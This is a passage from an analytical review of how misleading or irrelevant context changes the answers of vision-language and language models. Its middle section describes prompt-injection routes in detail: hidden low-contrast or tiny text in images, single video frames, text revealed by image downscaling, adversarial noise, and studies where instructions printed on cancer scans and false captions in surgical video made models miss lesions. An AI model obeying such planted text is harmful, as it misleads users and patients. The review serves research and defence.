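Irrelevant text, unlike a conflicting source, offers no rival answer, so any effect must come from its presence or from the way the prompt introduces it. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* tests four fairly old open models on yes/no questions about images from four benchmarks. The added text is a Wikipedia sentence of 13 to 30 words, which the researchers checked for resemblance to the image. It follows the question either alone (the neutral condition) or after a line introducing it as a caption "possibly related to the image" (the framed condition).

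The researchers count every answer that changes, in either direction, as a share of all questions, so their figures aren't comparable with flip rates. Neutral sentences changed between 2.3% and 20.5% of answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Framing affected some models much more than others. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, it raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of changed answers from 4.3% to 42.0% and lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 60.1%. InternVL3 changed 7.8% of its answers without the framing and 7.9% with it.

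Most of the movement was towards "no". For Qwen2-VL-7B on MME, the share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points in the framed condition. To describe the shift, the researchers define a margin for each question:

- m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes", and a larger one means that it does so more strongly. If m₀ is the margin without the added text and m_c the margin with it, the two fit a straight line fairly well:

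- m_c ≈ a × m₀ + b

This is an affine relation, meaning a scaling followed by a shift. The slope a was usually below one, which weakened the model's preference in either direction, and a negative b then pushed every answer towards "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, a was 0.554 and b was −1.046 in the framed condition. If the original margin is 1.5, the model gives "yes" about 4.5 times the probability of "no". The new margin is 0.554 × 1.5 − 1.046 = −0.215, so the answer becomes "no". The original margin must exceed m₀ = −b/a, here about 1.9, for the answer to stay "yes", which means "yes" must originally have been more than six and a half times as likely as "no".

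The changes should therefore be concentrated among answers that were already close, and they were. This model changed 42.2% of its answers in the third of questions with the smallest margins, compared with 0.1% in the third with the largest.

A simple argument suggests why a line fits. Attention weights add up to one, so new tokens take some of the weight that the picture and question had. Let Z_O be the total unnormalised attention on the original tokens and Z_C the total on the added ones. The original tokens keep a share λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C), and if the later processing is roughly linear, then:

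- m_c ≈ λ × m₀ + (1 − λ) × m_C

Here m_C is the margin that the added text would produce alone. The slope a is λ, and b is (1 − λ) × m_C. On this account, even helpful text should weaken the original judgement somewhat. The slope was below one both when the researchers added sentences that agreed with the correct answer (0.626) and when they added conflicting sentences (0.367).

The line accounts for 90% of the variation in LLaVA's margins on POPE, but only 42% for Qwen2-VL-7B on MME, where the most answers changed. The direction of the shift depends on the answer words. When LLaVA had to reply "true" or "false", framed text raised its share of positive answers on POPE from 44.1% to 86.6%, so irrelevant text doesn't make models generally more sceptical. The original judgement weakened under both wordings, though.

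Position and wording mattered here as well. On POPE, 3.7% of LLaVA's answers changed when the framed sentence came before the question, and 16.5% changed when it came after. (The main results give only 2.3% for what appears to be the same condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.) Announcing a caption changed 13.5% of answers even when no caption followed. Much of the harm attributed to the irrelevant sentence may therefore come from the line that introduces it.

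Irrelevant images can also mislead models. *Back to the Question* (2026) examines questions about one image when the model is also given several others as distractors. In Qwen2.5-VL with five distractors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the distractors into the text tokens in some of the model's middle layers. This corrected 47% of the failures and made 5% of the previously right answers wrong. The distractors had changed how the model processed the question itself, which is hard to describe as trusting one source over another.

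### Changes that average accuracy hides

Two studies that tested language models without images show that such effects are easy to miss. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words made from random letters before questions from four text-only benchmarks. They ran eight models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question 20 times with the invented words and 20 times without them.

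For question i, let Δᵢ be the change in the share of right answers. The study reports two measures besides the average change:

- instability = the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions
- worst-tail degradation = the average fall among the tenth of questions that suffered most

Gains and losses cancel out in average accuracy but not in instability. Repeated sampling would produce some apparent instability even if the words had no effect, so the researchers estimated that amount from the runs without the words and subtracted it.

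GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, but its instability reached 4.9%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6%, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points. On the same questions, Mistral Large 3's average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.2 points.

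Which questions suffered depended on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the correlation between one model's changes and another's averaged 0.00. Within a single model the pattern was repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the trials. The effect therefore isn't random noise, but it can't be predicted from the questions alone. A model's uncertainty about a question gave some indication of how much its accuracy would change, but almost no indication of whether it would rise or fall. In the image study, small margins similarly indicated which answers were vulnerable.

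Reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step on MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. For GPT-5.4, a low level of reasoning gave most of the benefit, and going from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss further.

The second study used text closer to what users write. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on mathematics, health questions and harmful requests, again without images. The researchers added one of four "baits": a wrong answer suggested after the question, a false note before it, the follow-up "Are you sure?", or a remark on the same topic that contained no clue to the answer. Their degradation rate, which is the same measure as the flip rate, exceeded 15% for all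 four baits.

On the health questions, the remark that contained no clue lowered performance the most, with a degradation rate of 27.2%. If the models failed mainly because they deferred to a false claim, the suggested wrong answer should have lowered performance more than this remark did. Invented conversations that hinted at the user's first language, education or manner also lowered performance, with degradation rates above 17% on health questions and up to 12.5% on harmful requests.

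These rates are less reliable than those of Zhang, Koyejo and Yang. One of the mathematics sets has only 15 problems, and the health and harmful-request results each rest on 100 questions. For the harmful requests, an automatic judge confirmed that the altered version preserved the original task in only 35% of cases, partly because the judge refused to assess some of them. A language model also graded the health answers. The degradation rates include any changes that a plain rerun would have produced, so 27.2% is an upper estimate of the added remark's effect.

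## The view that models cannot separate trusted from untrusted input

Computer security specialists trace the problem to who wrote the context. A model receives material from strangers as well as from its user, and nothing enforces whose instructions it follows. If a photograph contains a printed command, the model may carry it out as though the user had typed it. On this view, a model can interpret the image correctly and have no bias toward text, yet still answer wrongly because it followed the wrong person's instructions.

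### Commands and data in one sequence

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that researchers first described in the 1990s. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

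In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, a technical director there, argues that language models do not distinguish instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to put some instructions above others, or label the CV as data, but in his view these methods only overlay the distinction on a technology that does not make it.

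Pictures make it harder for a model to tell who wrote the text it reads, because they usually arrive inside the user's turn. Chat systems use special tokens to show where that turn begins. If a user uploads a photograph of a shop window with a poster in it, the poster's words are therefore marked as part of the user's turn, and the model has to work out from the picture itself that someone else wrote them.

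David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary program with this flaw, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk. When the model only answers questions, the attacker exploits the user's trust in the answer.

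An inability to separate trusted from untrusted input would help explain why the models in Deng and colleagues' study often followed false text despite a warning, and why telling the models in Li and colleagues' study to prioritise the image did little to reduce the order effect. A warning about which source to trust is only more text in the sequence, so nothing forces the model to apply it.

### Direct and indirect injection

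In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, usually to make an application do something that its developer didn't intend. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in material from elsewhere, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see it. The direct form is mainly a problem for the developer, whereas the indirect form harms users by giving them answers that somebody else chose.

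Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" that September. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) then described the indirect form and demonstrated it against several systems, including GPT-4. In this form, an attacker writes instructions into outside material that an application later fetches for the model, and so needs no access to the conversation.

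Many of the best-known cases involve stolen data or unauthorised actions, but an injected instruction can also change only the model's answer. In December 2024, The Guardian reported that hidden text on a web page could make ChatGPT's search tool give a favourable assessment despite negative reviews. In 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some academic papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give positive reviews.

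In October 2023, Willison recorded an early case involving an image. The picture looked like a blank white square but contained off-white text telling the model to mention a sale at a shop. When asked about the picture, GPT-4 mentioned the sale. Because the picture had no other content, the case shows that a model will follow instructions in an image, but not that it will abandon a correct reading of the image to do so.

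### Routes through images and video

The simplest way to inject an instruction through an image is to write it as legible text. The model's image encoder processes the words on a sign, on a label or in a caption burned into a video frame, and typographic attacks had already shown that such encoders respond readily to written words. The only difference between an injected instruction and the "iPod" label is that the instruction tells the model what to do.

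Models can also read text that people overlook, which may be very small or nearly the same colour as its background. A person looks at the part of the picture that matters, such as the tumour in a scan, but the encoder also processes the empty margin.

A third route, adversarial noise, uses no writing at all. In the notation of Jain and colleagues, the attacker adds a pattern of small changes, δ, to the input X and searches for the δ that solves this problem:

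- minimise L(F(X + δ; θ), Y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Y* is the output the attacker wants, and the loss L measures how far the model's actual output is from Y*. The limit ε keeps the change too small for people to notice. An untargeted attack instead maximises the distance from the correct output, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

This route only partly fits the security view. The view applies when the pattern makes the model act as though it had read a command, since the model is then following an instruction from an untrusted source. But the pattern can also make a cat look like a dog to the encoder. No instruction is involved in that case, so a model that followed only trusted instructions would still answer "dog".

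An image can also change before it reaches the model's encoder. Software often shrinks large images by combining neighbouring pixels, which can turn what looks like texture at full size into readable words. The model then receives words that the user did not see. Similarly, when a system transcribes speech or extracts the writing in an image and passes the result to the model as ordinary text, that text may include words that nobody heard or noticed.

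Video gives an attacker more places to put text, because a command can appear in a single frame, which a viewer would see for only 0.04 seconds at 25 frames per second. Frame sampling may discard that frame, but if it doesn't, the frame makes up a much larger share of the model's input than it did of the original video. There is still little research on this. Of the 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues compared, 58 involved images or video, but only four were specifically about video.

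A filter on typed text misses all of these routes because the command arrives in a picture, video or recording. A developer could extract any writing from the image and filter that, but this would miss text too faint for the extraction software, and a computed pattern contains no writing to extract. A check on the full-size picture would also miss words that appear only after shrinking. Even when the words are extracted, blocking known phrases works poorly because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

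### Instructions printed on medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether an injected instruction makes a model omit something it would otherwise have reported. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six kinds of image: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue samples. The models had to describe each image and fill in a template asking about abnormalities.

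The injected instruction was to name the organ but describe it as healthy. The researchers placed it in the typed prompt, in the patient's image, or in a separate image that the model received just before the patient's. When it was in an image, they used large high-contrast text, low-contrast text or tiny text. They ran every combination three times, and a physician judged whether each answer had missed the lesion.

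The researchers included only models that recognised the organ at least half the time without any injection. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core met this standard. They could not include Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards stopped it from answering questions about radiology images.

| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it | Difference | Estimated minimum flip rate |
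|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 35 points | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 points | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 points | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 points | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues call the difference between the two miss rates the attack success rate. (They report 33% for Claude 3 Opus, two points less than their miss rates imply.) The difference understates the effect on a model that misses many lesions even without the attack. Reka Core found only 59% of the lesions without it, so its attack success rate could not exceed 59%.

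The last column, calculated from their miss rates, allows for this. Out of 100 images, GPT-4o would find the lesion in 78 without the instruction and in only 11 with it. It must therefore have lost at least 67 of the 78, or 86%, and more if the instruction happened to turn any misses into finds. By this measure Reka Core was as easy to mislead as GPT-4o. The estimates for Reka Core and Claude 3 Opus are rougher than the others, because the analysis includes only 104 and 81 of the 162 answers that the design should have produced for each. (The paper gives a total of 594 attacks, but the numbers for the four models add up to 509.)

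The instruction worked on every kind of image, with average attack success rates ranging from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue samples. But there were three patients per kind of image, and only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

The hidden instruction worked in both the typed prompt and the image, as the security view predicts, because on that view the route matters less than the model's tendency to obey. An instruction in the preceding image had less effect. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that safeguards are more likely to intervene once the model has written out the hidden instruction in a reply. But that instruction was also further from the question, and position alone can change which source a model follows.

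Making the text harder to see had little effect on the results for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low-contrast text was much less effective against the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% with the standard text to 33% with the low-contrast text, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 69% to 14%. Claude 3 Opus missed fewer lesions with the low-contrast instruction than with no instruction. It probably couldn't read the text. If so, a model that reads such text better would not have the same resistance.

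The study gives some evidence that the models were following instructions rather than changing their reading of the scan. The researchers mention answers that reported no abnormalities but added that the model had ignored them as instructed, which shows that the model had recognized the instruction. The researchers counted such answers as harmless because a doctor reading one would be warned, so the miss rates leave out some cases in which a model followed the instruction.

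Still, the injected sentence both gave a command and named the false answer, "healthy", which a model could have treated as information about the patient. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed one condition in which the image carried only a statement that the organ was healthy, and another in which it carried a command unrelated to the diagnosis.

### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

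In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, released its current list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells AI security testing, points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline. Prompt injection is again first, labelled LLM01:2026. The entry now covers instructions hidden in images and audio as well as text. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Invicti, another security company, describes this route as mostly undefended.

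Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's ranking reflects expert opinion more than recorded harm. OWASP gave three quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to data on 7,714 incidents. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to fight it, so few successful attacks reach a public database.

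That may be right, but the record would look the same if the problem were simply rare. Changed answers are also especially likely to go uncounted. If a hidden instruction makes a model miss a tumour, the result looks like an ordinary mistake, and nobody has much reason to search the margin of the scan for text.

Neither OWASP nor the NCSC expects a complete fix. OWASP tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit in advance what the model can do when that happens. Its advice, as Invicti quotes it, begins "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". In the announcement accompanying the list, Steve Wilson, the project's founder, likewise told developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled. David C of the NCSC writes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be, and that a system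 that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

They argue that a database with parameterised queries can guarantee that it won't run a visitor's text as a command, whereas a language model can only become less likely to follow untrusted instructions. How much less likely depends on training. All four models in the medical study lacked an enforced boundary, yet with the injected instruction Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 57% of lesions and Reka Core missed 92%. Adding a reminder to behave ethically to the prompt cut the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other models. So the missing boundary may explain why injection is possible, but it doesn't explain how often it succeeds.

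OWASP's advice also protects better against harmful actions than against harmful answers. If a developer prevents a model that reads strangers' emails from sending any, an injected instruction to forward someone's inbox will fail. The models in the medical study had no tools to restrict. The harm came from the diagnosis itself, so the only protection left was for someone else to look at the scan.

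### Misleading context that contains no instruction

The main difficulty for the security view is that much misleading context contains no instructions. Examples include the note about rare blue buses, a false description of a pizza, and an X-ray from the wrong patient. A model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from everything else would correctly classify the false description as data. But it is supposed to answer from data, so it could still answer "broccoli".

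*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage false statements can do even when they contain no command. The researchers used 100 short video clips, mostly from keyhole surgery, and asked four models questions such as whether bleeding was visible or whether a needle was still inside the patient. They then added a false statement, either as a sentence in the question or as a small caption in the corner of the video. The captions imitated the status display of an automatic detection system, with messages such as "no needle found".

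These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over all the tasks:

| Model | No false text | False sentence in the question | Caption in first frame | Caption in last frame | Caption in first half | Caption throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
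| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

The same reasoning as for the cancer images implies that the caption shown throughout each clip flipped at least 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers and at least 77% of Qwen's. For the injected instruction, the minimum was 48% to 86%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the figures don't show which kind of text is stronger, but the caption changed answers without giving a command. Showing it in a single frame lowered Qwen's score by 31 points, even though most clips had about 750 frames.

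The study did not test truthful or neutral captions, so part of the loss could come from the mere presence of a caption. The content clearly mattered at least for Qwen. A caption reporting bleeding lowered its accuracy from 70% to 3% on ten clips without bleeding. Random guessing on a yes/no question would have given about 50%, so the caption must have pushed Qwen towards the false answer. A caption reporting no bleeding also lowered every model's accuracy on clips that showed bleeding.

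When the researchers disguised the false statement as a routine equipment readout, o4-mini-high's accuracy on the bleeding clips still fell from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the standard caption. The two Gemini models resisted the disguised version better than the standard one. A filter that searched for commands would not flag any of these captions, because a working detector would display the same words when there was no bleeding.

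Zhang, Qadir and colleagues call all of this prompt injection. OWASP's definition allows that, because it includes any input that changes a model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend. But the standard explanation of prompt injection, that a model can't tell instructions from data, doesn't apply to a caption that gives no instruction. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues instead explain their results by saying that text often has a disproportionate influence on these models, and that the models have no principled way to decide between conflicting sources.

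A defender of the security view can reply that the boundary should also apply to facts, so that the model distinguishes which sources it may rely on as well as whose instructions it may follow. That would deal with a caption planted by an attacker, if the model could identify who planted it. The false captions in the surgical study make this difficult because they are presented as the output of a detector, which would normally be a good source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that language models trust an answer more when the text attributes it to a tool.

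Many of the errors would remain even if models had a reliable record of who wrote what. In *MC-CXR*, a trusted hospital could supply the wrong patient's X-ray by mistake. In Zhang, Ding and colleagues' study, the false claims about photographs came from the user, who is entitled to instruct the model. Wang and colleagues misled their models with true statements about the wrong date, and random Wikipedia sentences, which nobody wrote to deceive, also changed answers.

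A model that ignored every note whose author it couldn't verify would also lose the help of truthful notes, such as those that more than tripled Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on chest X-rays.

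## The view that following context is useful and only misapplied

Truthful notes help models so much that some errors may be a side effect of a useful tendency to follow context. On this view, a model that reads a false description and answers "broccoli" is doing what its developers would want if the description were true, but it is poor at estimating how reliable a source is.

### When context should change the answer

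Captions and records supply facts that images don't show, such as when someone took a photograph or which drugs an X-rayed patient takes. Retrieved pages can also correct a model's outdated knowledge. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. It named Joe Biden, who was president when the model was trained. The model should change that answer if given a current news report, but it named an "Oliver Trump" when the researchers supplied a sentence saying he had won the 2024 election.

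In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of following text. They asked 20 multimodal models where 5,111 photographs were taken. They also tested versions in which image-editing software had erased the writing on signs or replaced it with writing that pointed to another place. An exact location scored 100 points and an error of 138 km scored 50. The models averaged 47.1 with the real writing, 37.7 with the writing erased and 29.9 with the conflicting writing. Real signs helped every model, and ignoring them would have lowered the average score on the original photographs by more than nine points. Models scored highest on images whose real signs named a specific place, but their scores on these images also fell the most when the text was false.

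Accurate on-screen claims also help with questions about video, and text helps some models interpret the picture itself. But the habit of learning from context doesn't fully explain the results of the sign experiment. Unrelated writing, which pointed to no particular place, still increased the average error by 959 km compared with erased signs, while conflicting writing increased it by 1,577 km.

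Tests that tell models to trust the image most don't measure the benefit of following context. For example, Deng and colleagues' prompt for web pages told models to treat the screenshot as the primary source. Such a test measures whether a model obeys that rule, but can't show whether the rule is a good one. Pan and colleagues also used a benchmark in which the text supports the right answer and the picture misleads, so a model that always trusted the picture would fail.

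### A calculation with two sources

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, A and B. The model's reading of the image says A, and such readings are right 70% of the time. An independent note says B, and such notes are right 90% of the time. If B is true, the reading is wrong and the note is right. If A is true, the reading is right and the note is wrong. The odds are therefore:

- B : A = (0.3 × 0.9) : (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 : 0.07

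The probability of B is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%, so the model should follow the note. If such notes were right only half the time, the probability of B would be 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%, and the model should keep A.

Over 100 questions of the first kind, following the note would correct a wrong reading of the image 27 times and replace a correct one with a wrong answer 7 times, raising accuracy from 70% to 90%. But a benchmark of false notes contains only cases like those seven, so the same model would have a flip rate of 100% on it. A model with a sensible policy can therefore have a high flip rate under false context. To judge the policy, researchers also need to know how often notes are false in actual use.

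The calculation assumes that the sources err independently. Suppose three notes give B as the answer, and each is right 60% of the time. The probability of B would be about 59% if three people wrote the notes independently, but it should stay at 39%, as with one note, if two are copies of the first. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of language models without images, found that models prefer sources reputed to be more credible but also give extra weight to repeated claims.

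### How closely models follow the calculation

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which gives a rule that researchers can fit to a model's choices. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used this form:

- s = π + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V

Here s is the logarithm of the odds for the text's answer against the image's answer, and π is the value of s when the model has only the question. Adding only the text to the question changes s by e_T, and adding only the image changes it by e_V. The weights β_T and β_V show how much each source counts when the model has both. In the worked example, π is 0 and both weights are 1.

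In one study, researchers gave four small open models 2,765 conflicts between text and image, without declaring either source correct. They blurred the images and replaced random words in the text. They fitted a rule that combines the two sources, each with its own weight, to cases in which at most one source was damaged. They then used it to predict the models' preferences on new examples, including cases in which both sources were damaged. The rule explained between 69% and 86% of the variation. A rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more certain explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources.

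These results also fit the suggestion, drawn from Deng and colleagues' experiment, that models follow text because it is easier to answer from. With undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. Two of the models gave the image's evidence more weight but could still follow the text because its evidence was so much stronger. The weights predicted the effects of new kinds of damage, which counts against the claim that models have no stable rule. However, the researchers fitted the weights separately for each dataset.

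*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared models with an ideal observer, which weights each source by the model's own accuracy with that source alone. All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did. But their average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, so some models barely used the image.

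None of this shows that models can recognise a falsehood. The term e_T measures how strongly a passage points the model to an answer, so a clearly written false passage can score very high. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) similarly distinguish a source's legibility from its correctness. The six open models they tested generally relied less on a source as it became harder to read, but blurring a chart doesn't make its numbers less correct.

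The evidence on judging truth, mostly from language models without images, is less favourable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that a source's popularity affected their answers more than its reliability did, although both effects were small. Wang and colleagues asked their six models whether a true statement about the wrong date, place or person applied to the question. The models correctly said that it didn't in only 62.4% of cases. Even when they judged correctly, they chose the trap answer on 20.3% of the questions they had answered correctly without context, though Wang and colleagues asked for the judgement and the answer in separate sessions.

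Wang and colleagues also found that the order of the passages affected the answers. When they supplied a correct passage along with the false one, models chose the trap answer 3.9% of the time if the correct passage came first and 38.1% if the false one did. The calculation multiplies odds, which gives the same result in any order, so an imperfect estimate of reliability can't be the whole explanation.

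### When a false rule comes with examples

*When Context Misleads: In-context Learning with Jurisdiction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether language models can identify when a rule in the context applies. The study is text-only and comes from a different team than *SIGNPOST-Bench*. Its benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. The team adapted 200 of the theories from pseudoscience on the internet and invented the rest in the same style.

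In one question, a user claims that every moving object has a "motion force" equal to its mass times its final speed, divided by the time taken, and gives three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. The correct formula uses the change in speed, which gives 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

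If N_R is the number of answers that match reality and N_C the number that match the false rule, then:

- Reality Rate = N_R / (N_R + N_C)

The rate leaves out all other answers. It also differs from the resist rate because it includes questions that the model might have got wrong without the misleading context.

These are the results for six leading models of mid-2026:

| Model | Matches reality | Matches the false rule | Other | Reality Rate |
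|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 10.00% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 9.97% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 7.60% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 8.11% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 10.06% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 5.20% | 13.56% |

*When Context Misleads* also tests Qwen3 base models, which have not been further trained to act as chat assistants. Between the versions with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy on a separate test of learning rules from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. The paper describes the Reality Rate as falling overall as model size increases, but the 4-billion and 8-billion versions scored 27.66% and 27.51%, so nearly all of the fall came between 8 and 14 billion parameters. It is safer to conclude that larger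 models were much better at learning a rule but no better at judging whether it applied.

The worked examples caused most of the drop in the base models' Reality Rate. Removing them raised it by an average of 29.83 points, while removing only the user's claim raised it by 7.53.

However, the test is ambiguous. In the printed example, the user defines "motion force" as the object's actual average net force, then asks for the actual average net force. A model that answers 24 may be using the user's definition rather than accepting the theory. Hints such as "The true answer is B" are ambiguous in the same way. The automatic scoring may also slightly understate resistance. In a sample of 100 responses that mentioned both answers, a human judged that 54 settled on the correct answer, but the scoring software counted only 47 of those as correct.

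Training experiments give better evidence that following context and judging it are separate skills. The researchers trained models on pairs of tasks in which the demonstrated rule applied to only one. Llama-3.1-8B's Reality Rate rose from 20.50% to 43.33%, and its score for learning valid rules rose from 64.31% to 69.25%. Qwen3-14B also improved on both, but Qwen3-4B's Reality Rate barely changed. An existing method that trains models to learn from examples, but not when to reject them, lowered Llama's Reality Rate to 4.28%, though it also improved the learning of valid rules. At least some models, then, can get better at judging context without getting worse at using it.

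### Whether a model's uncertainty reveals bad context

If a model became less certain whenever false context changed its answer, software could use that uncertainty as a warning. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this happens in three language models, again using only text. They took 3,000 factual questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading versions of the passages. Each model answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one.

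The researchers then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with the misleading one. All three models showed low uncertainty in these wrong answers, often lower than in their original right answers. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, showed little change in uncertainty.

The measure needs some care. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score. Zhou and colleagues take the K highest scores, a₁ to a_K, and define uncertainty as:

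- uncertainty = K / [(a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

This equals 1 / (ā + 1), where ā is the average of those scores. Adding the same amount to every score would lower the uncertainty without changing any probability, so low uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives one answer a much higher probability than the others.

The prompt told the models to "Answer ONLY with the facts listed" in the sources, so a model could be certain about what the passage contained without being certain that it was true. The experiment shows that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the models believed the false passages.

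Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict wrong answers from the models' internal activity. These generally worked better than uncertainty alone, but the researchers did not test them on answers that misleading context had changed.

### When an attacker chooses the note

A defender of the security view can object that the calculation fails when an attacker chooses the note. Notes in a hospital's records may be right 90% of the time, but that average does not apply to a note somebody planted to hide a tumour. An attacker can also imitate whatever makes a source look reliable.

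Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, show how well such imitation can work on language models, again without images. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a plausible method and sometimes added statistics, which in some versions were impossible, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for the number of customers. When that source stood alone against the others, impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

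Yet when the researchers showed the claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time, though the models were much worse at spotting some other flaws. This supports the idea that models can have the right judgement but fail to apply it. It also supports the security reply, because a forger only needs to defeat the judgement the model uses. Telling the models to check the statistics reduced the influence of both impossible statistics and valid evidence. The reduction was much larger for impossible statistics with Claude Opus 4.5, but about the same for both with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

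A defender of following context can answer that the calculation is still valid when there is an attacker, but the numbers change. If an attacker would write B whether or not B were true, the note is equally likely in both cases. The 0.9 and 0.1 both become 1, the odds return to 0.3 to 0.7, and the model should keep A. The calculation should therefore use the reliability of a note from this source, given who could have altered it and what they would gain. A record that only hospital staff can edit deserves more trust than a web page that anyone can change.

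A source's past accuracy may also help a model decide whether to trust it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work in which models used a record of earlier exchanges to adjust their trust in other models. An attacker could still build a good record before exploiting it, or take over a source that already has one.

Rejecting every uncertain note would also add errors where attacks are rare. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests target worst cases and that users may rarely write deliberately misleading prompts. In the worked example, ignoring the notes would avoid 7 errors and cause 27. Training a model not to defer can also make it reject valid corrections. But errors differ in seriousness, and seven missed tumours could matter more than 27 smaller mistakes. The answer also works only if the model can identify who could have written the note, which the false surgical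 captions made difficult.

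## Are false evidence and injected instructions the same weakness?

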